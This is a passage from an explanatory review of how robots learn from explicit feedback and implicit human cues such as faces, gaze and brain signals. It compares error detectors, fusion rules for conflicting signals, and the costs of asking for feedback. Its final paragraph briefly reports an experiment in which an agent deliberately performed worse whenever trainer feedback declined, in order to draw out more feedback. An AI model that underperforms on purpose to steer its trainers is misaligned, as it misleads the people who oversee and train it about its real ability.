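Response time, an implicit signal but not a social one, can also set how much a choice between two options counts. A common model in psychology, the drift-diffusion model, explains why quick choices suggest strong preferences. The person accumulates noisy evidence for one option or the other and chooses when the total reaches a limit in either direction. The stronger the preference, the faster the evidence drifts towards the preferred option. With drift v, a limit at distance a on each side and noise of standard size,

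P(preferred option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

Here is what the model predicts for a = 1:

| Strength of preference (v) | Chooses the preferred option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

The choices hardly change between the last two rows, but the response time halves. If the pizza robot holds up mushrooms and olives and the person always picks mushrooms, the robot needs the response times to tell a clear preference from a very strong one. When the preference is weak, the choices vary, so the response times add less information.

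The model accounts only for time spent deciding, so someone who wipes the dough off their hands before answering, or who didn't hear the question, looks undecided. Gaze could also help here if the robot started timing only when the person looked at the two toppings.

### When attention is a poor guide

People look away for reasons that have nothing to do with their feedback. A cook who has watched the robot pass the right ingredient may press "good job" while turning to check the oven. If the robot interprets the head turn as doubt and lowers C from 0.9 to 0.6, it needs six such presses to learn as much as it should have learned from one.

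Discounting every press made without a look would hurt practised teachers most, because they no longer need to look. In the cup-sorting study, participants at the copying desk could hear the robot putting cups down, and three of them suggested changes to make teaching from there easier, such as giving feedback remotely. Someone who knows the routine might judge the robot accurately by ear. The robot would then learn more slowly from its most experienced teacher, who might reasonably conclude that the button doesn't work.

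Measuring C separately for each person, with and without a look, would show that this teacher's presses are equally reliable either way. But that takes many presses, and a beginner's reliability changes with practice. Until the robot has enough data, a small difference between the two values is safer than a large one.

Mistaking a distracted person for an attentive one is harder to notice than the reverse. A person can face the robot for a minute while listening to a phone call and take in nothing it does. The camera still registers full attention, and if this person normally rewards good moves, the robot treats each silence as 6 to 1 evidence that it has done something wrong.

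## Using a reaction to call for an explicit correction

An eye roll tells the robot that something is wrong, but not which ingredient the person wanted. A spoken "pepperoni first" is much clearer, but the person has to decide that it is worth saying. A robot can divide the work between the two, stopping when it detects a reaction and learning only from the explicit answer that follows. In the pizza scene, the steps would be:

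1. Detect: the robot passes the cheese, the person rolls their eyes, and the decoder's estimate that something is wrong crosses a threshold.
2. Pause: the robot stops before it fetches the next ingredient.
3. Ask or wait: it asks whether the person wanted something else, or stays still for a few seconds in case they say so.
4. Receive the correction: the person says "pepperoni".
5. Update: the robot records that pepperoni was right at this point and cheese was wrong.

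The robot doesn't use the eye roll in the last step, so if it mistakes a yawn for one, it only asks an unnecessary question. The person's correction also identifies the right ingredient, which pressing "bad job" doesn't do.

### Stopping a robot with a brain signal

DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues (2018), in *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals*, built a live system that covers the first four steps. A person sat behind a robot arm and watched it move a power drill towards one of three targets on a mock aircraft fuselage. Before each movement, a light briefly showed the person the correct target. The robot then picked a target at random, with a 70% chance of being correct.

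Electrodes on the person's scalp recorded their brain activity, and a decoder examined the signal from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the movement began. If it found an error-related potential (ErrP), the robot stopped and lit up the target it had chosen. The person could then move the selection left or right by bending their right wrist one way or the other, and electrodes on the forearm detected these gestures. After 3.5 seconds without another gesture, the robot went ahead with the selected target. If the decoder found no ErrP, the robot kept moving, but the person could still interrupt it with a gesture.

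Seven untrained people each supervised one session. The robot's first choice was right in 69.5% of trials, and after supervision it ended at the right target in 97.3%. In most of the remaining failures, the system hadn't detected any gesture.

The muscle decoder was much more accurate than the ErrP decoder. When people made single gestures on cue, the muscle decoder gave one correct reading in 92.8% of trials. While they were supervising the robot, it recognised 85.2% of right gestures and 65.8% of left ones, and most of its misses came when people gestured in quick succession. In about five hours, it reported only 17 gestures that nobody had made. The ErrP decoder combined two neural networks. In offline tests, when given one error and one correct move, the better network could tell which was which about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The decoder's training data came from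 only three other people, so that new users could start without a calibration session.

The gestures may therefore account for most of the system's success in correcting mistakes. A person could correct any mistake by gesture alone, and DelPreto and colleagues did not test the system without the brain signal (ErrP). The signal also didn't make corrections quicker. Trials took 8.2 seconds longer than undisturbed ones when an ErrP stopped the robot and the person then chose a new target, but 5.6 seconds longer when the person interrupted by gesture. This may be because the interrupting gesture also began to change the target. With a real drill, stopping the arm early might still justify a few extra seconds.

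The robot also learned nothing from the corrections. It chose at random again on the next trial, so the fifth step was missing.

### Learning what a gesture means from brain signals

Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, reversed the roles of the two signals. The person makes a gesture as a command, and an ErrP then shows that the robot misunderstood it. The robot could move left, right or forward, and initially did not know what any gesture meant.

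A motion sensor recorded the person's hands, and the robot chose an action. Its only reward was 1 if the decoder then found no ErrP, and 0 if it found one. The robot learned with a contextual bandit, a method that chooses one action for the current situation (here, the gesture), receives one reward and does not plan further ahead.

Seven people controlled a simulated robot by following instructions, and seven controlled a real one with gestures they chose themselves. Before that, each person watched the robot carry out preprogrammed actions, 11% of them wrong, to provide training data for the decoder. The decoder's balanced accuracy was 91% with the simulated robot and 90% with the real one. Balanced accuracy averages the share of errors that a decoder catches and the share of correct actions that it does not flag, so guessing scores 50% however rare errors are. The real robot learned the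 correct meanings of the gestures.

Repetition helps the robot learn despite decoding errors. Suppose the decoder is right 90% of the time after both right and wrong actions. The right response to a gesture then earns an average reward of 0.9, and a wrong one earns 0.1. One misreading can mislead the robot, but the difference is obvious after a few repeats. But a robot that has to stop a drill before it reaches the wrong target has only one reading to go on. Accuracy still matters for learning. Achanccaray and colleagues describe later studies with this type of robot in which ErrP detection and learning performance correlated at 0.87 to 0.97.

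Without an explicit correction, the robot also has to find the right action by trial and error. With three actions and a perfect decoder, it makes an average of one wrong attempt per gesture. With 21 ingredients, it would average ten, but a person could end the search after the first mistake by naming the right ingredient.

### Detecting errors from faces

A camera can replace the electrodes if people's faces show that something has gone wrong. *On Using Social Signals to Enable Flexible Error-Aware HRI* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2023) recorded people's faces while robot arms made planned mistakes. Some participants built tables from plastic pipes with a robot, others cooked with one, and a third group watched one carry out a task they had just demonstrated. People visibly reacted to about 80% of the 126 errors, on average 3 seconds after the error began.

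The decoder received measurements of facial muscle movement three times a second. A neural network labelled each reading as "error" or "no error", and the decoder raised an alarm when enough recent readings were labelled "error". On average, the alarm came 5.5 seconds after the error began. The decoder missed 31% of errors and raised 1.1 false alarms per session.

The decoder did much better when people had nothing else to do, missing only 6% of errors among participants who were watching the robot but 61% among those building tables. In an average table-building session, which contained two errors, it caught at most 0.8 of them and raised 1.2 false alarms. Someone making a pizza is busy in much the same way as the table builders.

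Using a reaction could let the robot ask for a correction sooner. The table builders could say "report error" at any time, and took 12.4 seconds on average to do so. The decoder was 5.8 seconds faster than these spoken reports.

Stiber and colleagues also built a robot system that could respond to such alarms by asking the person whether an error had happened. If the person says yes, the robot acknowledges the mistake and runs a preprogrammed recovery. But the researchers switched automatic detection off for the table-building study, so the 5.8 seconds come from an analysis of the recordings and don't include the time the question would take. Until 2025, research on detecting robot errors from social signals relied on this kind of analysis after the event, so there is still little evidence on whether a live robot recovers sooner.

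If a robot pauses after a person's first frown, it might get an explanation without having to ask. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) examined reactions to robot errors outside the laboratory and found that almost 98% of errors drew a reaction. People typically began with implicit signals and followed with explicit ones, and they volunteered information for 58% of errors.

A robot that carries on after a mistake can also draw out more information, but the mistake gets worse. In one interaction, the robot dropped a coffee capsule, mimed loading it, closed the machine and brewed plain water. When errors spread in this way, about 64% of the consequences drew further reactions, most of them more explicit than before. One user suggested that the robot hadn't pressed hard enough to puncture the pod. That suggestion was useful, but it would have been better for the robot to stop when it dropped the capsule.

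### How well decoders do in open competitions

The ERR@HRI challenges give research teams shared recordings to test their error detectors on. The first, described in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024), supplied data from 700 minutes of sessions between 23 employees and a robotic well-being coach. The robot's mistakes, which included interrupting people and failing to answer, took up about 17% of the time in the test data. The organisers' detector used the face, voice and posture and was right 71% of the time, less often than a program that always reported "no mistake", which would have been right 83% of the time.

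The second challenge moved to conversations with a social robot or a voice assistant, and *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025) reports that two teams beat the organisers' baseline. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) released raw webcam video for two tasks. In the first, 45 people had watched clips of robots or humans, most of which showed failures, and the decoder had to predict from their faces whether a clip showed a failure. In the second, 29 people had watched clips that stopped before the outcome, and the decoder had to detect whether they expected a bad outcome. A robot that could detect this expectation could ask the person before making the mistake.

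| What the decoder had to detect | Signal | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot misunderstands a gesture (Kim and colleagues) | Brain activity | 90% |
| Robot coach makes a mistake (2024 baseline) | Face, voice and posture | 54% |
| Video shows a failure (2026 baseline) | Face | 50% |
| Viewer expects a bad outcome (2026 baseline) | Face | 57% |

The comparison gives the brain signal an advantage, because Kim and colleagues knew exactly when the robot had acted and could apply their decoder at those moments, while the decoder for the coach had to search whole sessions. The challenges also tested every decoder on people outside its training data. The baselines are starting points for other teams to improve on, and all three teams that entered the 2026 challenge beat at least one of them. But these baselines are close to chance, so a decoder that beats one may still be of little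 use in a kitchen.

### Choosing when and what to ask

A robot could also ask for feedback without waiting for a clear sign of an error. Candon (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Human Feedback to Better Learn from Explicit Human Feedback*, proposes that the robot predict how people are likely to react to an action and ask for feedback if the actual reaction is very different. For example, the robot brings an ingredient and predicts a smile, but the person keeps glancing at the recipe. A decoder trained to recognise annoyance might ignore these glances because they aren't complaints, but they are unusual at that moment, so it may be worth asking about them.

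This would also spare people some questions, because the robot wouldn't ask when it was already obvious how things were going or when the person was too distracted to give a good answer. But the robot would need a good idea of how the person normally reacts to the action. Otherwise, someone who always rereads the recipe would get a question every time.

*Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents* (Candon, 2023) lists three questions a robot could ask when it suspects a negative reaction: whether its last action was unwanted, what it should have done instead, or why the action was wrong. The best choice probably depends on how good the decoder is. Asking "What should I have passed you?" gets the correction in one step, but implies that the robot made a mistake. If most alarms are false, "Did you want the cheese now?" is quicker to answer and doesn't encourage the person to invent a complaint.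 Naming the action also helps because alarms can come late. The decoder that Stiber and colleagues tested took 5.5 seconds to raise one, and by then a robot may have started on something else. If it simply asked "Was that wrong?", it might attach the answer to the wrong action.

The third question could teach the robot the most. An answer like "Because the pepperoni goes under the cheese" applies to every later pizza, whereas "pepperoni" may only help with this one. But the robot would have to understand a free-form spoken explanation, and the person would have to stop and give one.

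Candon presents these ideas as future work in both papers and doesn't report testing them. Existing systems cover only parts of the loop. The drilling robot gets a correction but doesn't learn from it, the gesture robot learns without getting one, and the table-building robot can ask but then runs a fixed recovery.

### What false alarms cost

Even a fairly good detector can interrupt people mostly for no reason, because a competent robot makes few mistakes. Suppose 5% of a robot's actions are errors, and the detector catches 80% of errors and misfires on 10% of correct actions. In 100 actions there are 5 errors and 95 correct actions, which gives

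- useful interruptions: 5 × 0.8 = 4
- needless interruptions: 95 × 0.1 = 9.5

This detector has a balanced accuracy of 85%, far above the camera baselines in the table, but only 30% of the interruptions are useful, and the robot still misses one error.

The share of useful interruptions depends heavily on how often the robot is wrong. Here is the same detector with three error rates:

| Errors per 100 actions | Useful interruptions | Needless interruptions | Share useful |
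|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 7 | 77% |
| 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 7% |

The first row has roughly the error rate that DelPreto and colleagues programmed into their robot. Experimenters need frequent errors to collect enough data in a two-hour session, but frequent errors make a detector look more useful than it would be in a home. A robot that learns from its corrections makes fewer errors over time and so moves down the table. As it does, more of its questions become pointless unless it also raises its threshold for asking.

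A designer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alarm, but the robot will then miss more errors. If a stricter setting caught half the errors and misfired on 2% of correct actions, the robot in the second row would make 2.5 useful interruptions and 1.9 needless ones. Information about the task can also remove some false alarms, without making the system less sensitive to errors. The system that Stiber and colleagues built accepts an alarm only while the robot is moving, because in their task it couldn't make a mistake while standing still.

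The value of the remaining interruptions depends on what would have happened without them. If the person would have reported every error anyway, and the detector only brings each report forward by 5.8 seconds, as in the table-building recordings, then catching four errors saves about 23 seconds. If each needless question takes 3 seconds to answer, the 9.5 false alarms take 28.5 seconds, and the person would be better off without the detector. The detector saves time only if a needless question takes less than about 2.4 seconds to answer.

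A question is more useful when the person would otherwise have said nothing. The pizza maker thought that adding the cheese too early was too minor a mistake to report, so without the eye roll the robot would have repeated it every evening. One question could prevent all those repeats, which may justify asking several unnecessary questions. But people probably react less visibly to minor mistakes, so the detector is likely to catch fewer than 80% of them.

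Even needless questions can produce useful data. "No, the cheese is fine" explicitly approves the action and shows that the person's expression was not a complaint. The robot can use such answers to retrain its decoder for that person, much as a face-valuing agent uses button presses. This only works while people answer honestly, and after many needless questions, someone busy cooking may say "fine" to whatever the robot asks.

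## What systems do when a cue contradicts explicit feedback

A person teaching a robot may say "fine" while frowning, or press "bad job" while laughing. A robot that learns from both explicit feedback and social cues needs a rule for these conflicts, and the best rule depends on why the two disagree.

### Why reactions and presses disagree

Sometimes the robot has misread the reaction. People often smile when a robot gets something wrong. *Human strategies for correcting `human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025) cites Giuliani and colleagues, who found that people smiled more in error situations. It also reports more laughter at errors in its own experiment, in which a person played the robot. If the pizza robot drops the olives and the person laughs and presses "bad job", both signals fit the mistake, and they conflict only if the robot treats every laugh as approval.

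A reaction may also have nothing to do with the robot, like the Space Invaders player's dismay at losing a life. Candon told AIhub that a robot should filter out such reactions, as a person who can see the game does. The coffee robot in *Signal or 'Noise'* served 49 people in a public place, and they also reacted to things other than its errors, particularly in groups. Someone making a pizza with a friend may be smiling at the friend. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) warns that reactions are ambiguous without such context and can cause false alarms.

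In other cases both signals are correct but refer to different actions. Suppose the robot passes the cheese too early and then the pepperoni. The person presses "good job" for the pepperoni just as their face starts to show annoyance about the cheese. This could easily happen, since people in the recordings by Stiber and colleagues took an average of 3 seconds to react visibly to an error. The robot should then work out which action each signal refers to. If it compromises between the two signals instead, it will learn the wrong thing about both ingredients. A frown can also contradict earlier presses because the person has changed their mind. Candon notes that how people want to collaborate can vary even within one interaction.

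Finally, the button press may be wrong. The person may hit the wrong button or be mistaken about what the robot was doing, as Knox was in some of his own training sessions. They may also press "good job" to be polite, or to encourage a robot that is improving but has just made a mistake. A frown might then be the more accurate signal, but people don't always show their displeasure. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) tested whether a system could detect a social robot's misunderstandings from people's faces. After seeing the results, the researchers asked when people intend to give a robot negative feedback, and whether the robot's failure to respond had affected how people behaved.

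### Frowns and smiles in a dance lesson

In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task*, Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016) recorded both people's reactions to a robot and their explicit verdicts on its dancing. Eleven people taught a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance, one limb at a time. The robot copied the moves it had seen and asked whether it had danced correctly. The person answered "affirmative" or "negative", and had to teach a limb again after a "negative". The program made the robot commit one deliberate mistake per session, either adding three movements or leaving most of them out. Participants thought the study was about how well people can teach robots, so they had no reason to act out their reactions.

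Two coders then counted the reactions in the videos. People's behaviour mostly matched their verdicts. In one clear exception, a participant watching a demonstration frowned for a few seconds, sighed, closed their eyes, looked away and frowned again, then answered "affirmative". The paper doesn't report whether the robot had danced correctly that time, so we can't tell which signal was right. Another participant reported changing their tone on the word "affirmative" and complained that the robot hadn't reacted. In early tests of the setup, some people ignored mistakes because they wanted to move on, which is another reason to doubt an approving answer, especially when disapproval means more work.

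The coders' counts suggest that smiles often contradicted the verdict too. These are the average numbers of reactions each time the robot performed the moves for one limb:

| Reaction | Correct moves | Incorrect moves |
|---|---|---|
| Frown | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Head shake | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Smile | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Nod | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Hayes and colleagues counted a move as incorrect when the participant identified a mistake, so the smiles in the right-hand column came from people who went on to reject what the robot had done. Smiles and nods were about twice as frequent there as during correct moves, although the paper describes both as typical of correct ones. Part of the difference may be due to time, because the counts are per limb, not per second, and a mistake with three extra movements takes longer. Some participants also seemed amused by the robot's first mistake and less so by later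 ones. The figures are rough, because there were only eleven participants and three of them hardly reacted, but they are a good reason not to fix the value of a smile at +1 in advance.

### Three rules for one conflict

Suppose the pizza robot passes the cheese, and the person presses "good job" but frowns. Presses are right 90% of the time. Frowns are right 60% of the time as a sign of a mistake, provided the program counts each frown once and not once per video frame. Beforehand, the robot considered the cheese as likely to be right as wrong. The press alone would raise the probability that it was right to 90%, and the frown alone would lower it to 40%. The robot could combine them in three simple ways, shown here with the results for a smile that is also 60% reliable:

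| Rule | "Good job" and a frown | "Good job" and a smile |
|---|---|---|
| Let the press win | 90% | 90% |
| Multiply the evidence | 86% | 93% |
| Average the probabilities | 65% | 75% |

Designers who have a robot follow a button press when the person's reaction contradicts it are assuming that the reaction adds nothing once the person has pressed a button. The robot can still learn from a frown when the person hasn't pressed one.

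Multiplying is the same Bayesian update used in the earlier example of a press and a smile. Here it gives odds of 9 × 0.4/0.6 = 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%, assuming the reliabilities are accurate, the errors are independent and the starting odds are even.

Averaging gives (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 65%. This is reasonable if only one of the two signals can be trusted and the robot has no idea which. Otherwise the result is odd, because a smile that agrees with the press makes the robot less sure than the press alone. Trick, Herbert and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Bayesian Fusion of Multimodal Advice*, criticise averaging because an uncertain signal has as much influence as a certain one and agreement can't reduce the robot's uncertainty. They also describe two systems that learned to entertain people and averaged the probabilities of laughter calculated from video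 and from sound.

Under all three rules, the cheese was probably right. With two possibilities and even starting odds, multiplying and averaging always favor the more reliable signal, so a frown would outweigh a press only if frowns were more reliable. For a single conflict like this one, the choice of rule mainly affects how sure the robot is, and therefore how much it learns and whether it should ask.

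Conflicts are also common when one signal is weak. The press and the frown or smile disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42%

of cases. That is the rate when nobody is being polite and both signals are about the same action. The press is right in 36 of those 42 cases, which is the 86% in the table. A robot that asked a question after every conflict would therefore interrupt the person very often, and usually find that the press had been correct.

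### Combining spoken and gestured advice

Researchers have developed more elaborate rules for advice given by voice and gesture at the same time. Cruz, Parisi and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-modal Integration of Dynamic Audiovisual Patterns for an Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, had a trainer advise a humanoid robot learning to wipe a table. The trainer could give seven commands, such as "go left" or "clean". One program recognised the speech and another the gestures, and each produced a command and a confidence between 0 and 1.

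If the two commands differ, the robot takes the one with the higher confidence. It then calculates a combined confidence from the values for audio (γ_A) and vision (γ_V):

- if the commands match: φ = γ_A + γ_V
- if they differ: φ = |γ_A − γ_V|
- combined confidence = ln(1 + φ) / ln 3

Dividing by ln 3 keeps the result between 0 and 1. Agreement raises the combined confidence and disagreement lowers it. If the combined confidence does not exceed a threshold, the robot ignores the advice and chooses its own action. Of the four thresholds that Cruz and colleagues tried, 0.25 worked best.

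For the press and the frown, the rule gives φ = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a combined confidence of 0.24, so the robot would discard the press. With a smile instead, the combined confidence would be 0.83. These scores aren't probabilities, so we can't compare them directly with the percentages in the table. The rule drops conflicting advice whenever the two confidences differ by less than about 0.32, so a frown only slightly better than chance can cancel a press that is right nine times out of ten.

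Cruz and colleagues recorded each command four times and used the recordings to advise 100 simulated robots on 30% of their steps. The robots learned faster with both speech and gestures than with either alone, and ended with an average reward of about 0.4 instead of 0.3. But the speech program misidentified only one command in the recordings, and the gesture program made errors only when the trainer wasn't gesturing, so the experiment is a weak test of how the rule handles conflict.

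High confidence also means only that the robot has probably recognised the advice correctly. The trainer may still have given bad advice, as Cruz, Parisi and Wermter (2018) point out in *Multi-modal Feedback for Affordance-driven Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. They added a neural network that predicts the result of each action, so the robot can ignore advice that would leave it unable to finish the task, however confident the recognition programs are. This helped even when the prediction was available only 30% of the time. The same check could catch a mistaken "good job" for an action that ruins the pizza, but it can't determine whether the pepperoni goes on before the cheese, because either order produces a finished pizza.

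Trick and colleagues replace the combined confidence with multiplication. Each recognition program gives a probability to every possible action, and the robot multiplies them:

P(a | m₁, …, m_D) ∝ P(a | m₁) × … × P(a | m_D)

Here a is the advised action and m₁ to m_D are the data from D channels. ∝ means the robot rescales the products to add up to 1. This rule extends the multiplication rule from the table to any number of actions and channels, and it again assumes that the channels are independent and that all actions start out equally likely. The robot then picks an action at random according to these probabilities, so when two actions are almost equally likely it tries both.

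With more than two actions, the rules can pick different actions. Suppose the gesture program gives "flower" 55% and "flour" 45%, because the two objects stand next to each other. The speech program gives "flour" 22% and the other six actions 13% each. The rule from Cruz and colleagues picks "flower", with a combined confidence just above 0.25. Multiplying gives 0.55 × 0.13 = 0.072 for "flower" and 0.45 × 0.22 = 0.099 for "flour", so "flour" has a probability of 58%. Multiplication uses the gesture program's second choice, which the other rule discards.

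In a simulated grid world, Trick and colleagues compared a learner using multiplication, a learner using the rule from Cruz and colleagues, and a learner without advice. When both channels were correct, the two rules worked about equally well. When one channel confused left with right, the learner using multiplication learned faster. When that channel also confused up with down, multiplication was still reliably better than having no advice, but the rule from Cruz and colleagues no longer was.

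Ten people then used speech and gestures to teach a robot arm to make pancake batter. To create confusion, the task included a flower beside the flour and a roll, whose name sounds like "bowl". Each person advised the robot for 20 episodes under each rule, and the robot continued learning in simulation. Multiplication did better for six participants and about the same for four, and the overall difference in learning speed was statistically significant.

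Both systems combine deliberate signals. A trainer who says "flour" while pointing at it intends both signals to mean the same thing, so a conflict normally shows that a recognition program has made an error. But a frown and a "good job" can disagree even if the robot recognises both perfectly. Trick and colleagues leave facial expressions, gaze and correlated errors to future work. They also leave for later the option of having the robot ask for more information when the advice is too uncertain.

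### Keeping conflicting preferences open

The conflicts so far have each concerned a single action. A robot can also learn one reward function from all of a person's presses and another from all of their reactions, and the two can disagree. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) study this kind of conflict in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. At least one source is misleading, and the robot doesn't know which.

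Multiplying the two models' probabilities works badly when each is confident in a different answer. Suppose the robot's model of the presses gives 99% to pepperoni, 1% to olives and 0.001% to cheese as the next ingredient the person wants. Its model of the reactions gives 99% to cheese, 1% to olives and 0.001% to pepperoni. The products are about 0.00001 each for pepperoni and cheese, and 0.0001 for olives. After rescaling, olives have a probability of 83%, although both models gave them only 1%.

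Adding the two reward functions can also produce a choice that neither source supports. In another of their examples, an assistant must book one of four flights, costing $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours or $9 for 1 hour. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, so one reward function subtracts 1 point per dollar and 9 per hour. She has usually chosen cheaper flights, so the other subtracts 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. The $9 flight scores highest on the first function and the $1 flight on the second. Their sum subtracts 10 points per dollar and 10 per hour, so the $2 flight scores highest, at −70. The assistant would book it without any sign that it was unsure. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that it should keep all four flights in consideration and check with Alice before booking.

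Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), spreads the robot's belief over many reward functions:

1. The program picks a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a set of behaviours, a share b of which follow the first reward function and the rest the second.
3. It finds a single reward function that explains the whole set.
4. It repeats this many times, and the resulting reward functions represent what the person might want.

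If b = 0.3, for example, about 30% of the simulated pizzas would be based on the presses and 70% on the reactions. Wherever the two original reward functions lead to the same behaviour, every new one leads to it too, so the robot stays uncertain only where the sources disagree. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also prove that following any of the new reward functions is never worse for the person, on average, than following the worse of the two originals.

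A variant, MIRD-IF, allows for each source being right about some things and wrong about others. It is more likely than MIRD to include what the person wants, but it gives the robot less guidance. In a simulated kitchen, one source gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. Cake and toast both start with dough, so under MIRD the robot turns its flour into dough. MIRD-IF also allows for the possibility that both 3s are wrong, which would make pasta the best choice. Pasta needs flour, so under MIRD-IF the robot leaves the flour alone.

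### When uncertainty should lead to a question

A robot that isn't sure what the person wants can still do anything that suits all the possibilities. In the kitchen, if one source rewards only cake and the other only toast, it can make the dough. It should stop before baking, because that step rules out the toast. Krasheninnikov and colleagues achieve this by giving each action the score

Q(s, a) − λ × average over r of max(Q_r(s, wait) − Q_r(s, a), 0)

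Q(s, a) is the action's expected value given the robot's current beliefs, and Q_r(s, a) is its value if r is the true reward function. The second part measures how much the person could lose if the robot acts instead of waiting. The weight λ sets how cautious the robot is.

Suppose there is enough dough for one dish. The right dish is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and waiting one step multiplies the value by 0.98. If the robot is 50% sure that the person wants cake, baking it scores 0.5 − λ × 0.5 × 0.98. With λ = 1, baking scores 0.01 and waiting scores 0.49. The robot then bakes only if it is more than 98% sure, so it would wait even after a "good job" with no frown. With λ = 0.1, it bakes if it is more than 83% sure.

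That threshold lies between the results of the two simple rules. If the same percentages applied to the robot's confidence about the cake, a robot that multiplied the evidence from the press and the frown would be 86% sure and would bake, while one that averaged it would be 65% sure and would wait. The fusion rule can therefore determine whether the robot pauses to ask, even though both rules give the same dish as more likely.

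For the pizza robot, this means the same conflict doesn't always justify asking the person a question. Asking first is more worthwhile when the robot is about to spread the cheese itself than when it is only passing the cheese to the person, who can put it aside.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested their methods only in the toy kitchen, with reward functions written by hand or inferred from the kitchen's state. MIRD and MIRD-IF best kept one reward from overwhelming the other, though the robot occasionally did nothing when it should have made dough. The researchers did not test whether asking questions would resolve the conflict.

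### Should the press always win?

When a button press and a frown conflict, letting the press win is a sensible default. People choose which button to press, know which one they pressed, and can press the other if the robot responds badly. A frown may influence the robot without their knowledge, which makes the result hard to understand or contest. Someone who keeps pressing "good job" for the cheese but sees the robot bring it less often would have no obvious way to correct it. The robot also loses little information by ignoring a frown that is only 60% reliable, since using it would lower the probability that the person approved only from 90% to 86%. Facial decoders have performed close to chance in open competitions.

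But a press isn't always an accurate record of what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) make this point in *Inverse Reward Design* about reward functions that engineers write. An engineer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, so the robot should treat it as evidence about what the engineer wants and interpret it in light of those situations. The same reasoning applies to a "good job" that the person pressed out of politeness. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) argue in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that a robot should judge the reliability of explicit advice separately for each state, because someone who gives bad advice in one state may give useful advice in another.

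A frown could help identify the unreliable presses. Suppose that out of 100 "good job" presses, 90 are deserved and 10 are polite. The person frowns during 18 of the deserved ones because they are concentrating, and during 8 of the polite ones because they are annoyed. Of the 26 presses with a frown, 18 are deserved, or 69%. Of the 74 without one, 72 are deserved, or 97%. A frown is much better evidence here than it is on average, because the 60% covers all the person's frowns, including those that come with no press. Multiplying with the 60% would make the robot overestimate the chance that the press was right.

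A designer could measure how reliable "good job" presses are when the person frowns, in the same way as for presses with and without a look, and give those presses a lower confidence weight. If a mistake would have serious consequences, the robot could ask the person. A smile is a poor reason to doubt a "bad job" press, though, because people often smile at mistakes and have little reason to press "bad job" out of politeness.

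These proposals remain largely untested on spontaneous reactions. Trick and colleagues compared two fusion rules with real people, but used spoken and gestured advice. PIE doesn't use faces, and the only user in the face-valuing study posed the expressions. No study appears to have compared precedence, multiplication, averaging and MIRD when a person's spontaneous reaction contradicted their press.

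*REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) provides two datasets that contain both people's reactions to robots and their evaluative feedback over time. Researchers may be able to use them to count how often reactions and feedback disagree. To find out which signal was right, they would also need to know what each person really wanted.

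## Whether combining cues with explicit feedback saves teaching effort

Reading people's reactions makes a robot more complicated, and the reactions can conflict with the explicit feedback. The usual reason for accepting these drawbacks is that people would have less teaching to do. A robot saves teaching effort if it learns the same behaviour from fewer button presses or corrections, in less time, or with a lower self-reported workload for the teacher. The behaviour has to be the same because people can also reduce their effort by accepting a robot that performs worse.

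### Counting the whole cost

The saving also has to cover what the cues themselves cost the person:

saving = effort with explicit feedback alone − effort with both signals − effort of setting up the cues

Suppose the pizza maker needs 40 button presses to teach a recipe with buttons alone, and 30 if the robot also reads their face. If the decoder first needs 60 presses from this person to learn their expressions, the first recipe takes 90 presses instead of 40. The total number of presses doesn't match that of buttons alone until the sixth recipe, and only if the decoder works equally well for all six.

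Calibration can take up a large part of a short session. In the study of PIE, the system that learns from presses and task actions, Candon used one of each participant's four pizzas to fit the program's β values. Sensors can also be a burden. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* notes that Broekens' early experiment relied on nine stickers on the person's face.

Being expressive on request also takes effort. Trainers in the museum study got no time to practise because the researchers worried that people would tire of making faces. In the face-valuing experiment, the user pressed the button 78% less often with new objects, but nobody counted the smiles and frowns the user had to make on purpose. The press count also leaves out the effort of having to keep watching.

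### Why people press less as time goes on

Cues might help a robot most late in a session, when people rarely give explicit feedback. In the museum study, visitors taught Super Mario agents. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* reports that the number of steps in every 200 that received feedback rose at first and then fell sharply in all four conditions, even when people were competing against relatives or friends.

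The paper suggests that people get tired of giving explicit feedback. But they also have less feedback to give once the agent is doing well. The paper describes a learning method by MacGlashan and colleagues that assumes praise for the right action fades to zero as the agent comes to choose it every time. If that is why people stop giving feedback, cues don't need to make up for a shortage. In an experiment by Knox and colleagues, an agent deliberately behaved worse whenever its trainer's feedback became less frequent. The trainers gave more feedback, which suggests that they respond at least partly to the agent's need for it, but the agent performed worse.

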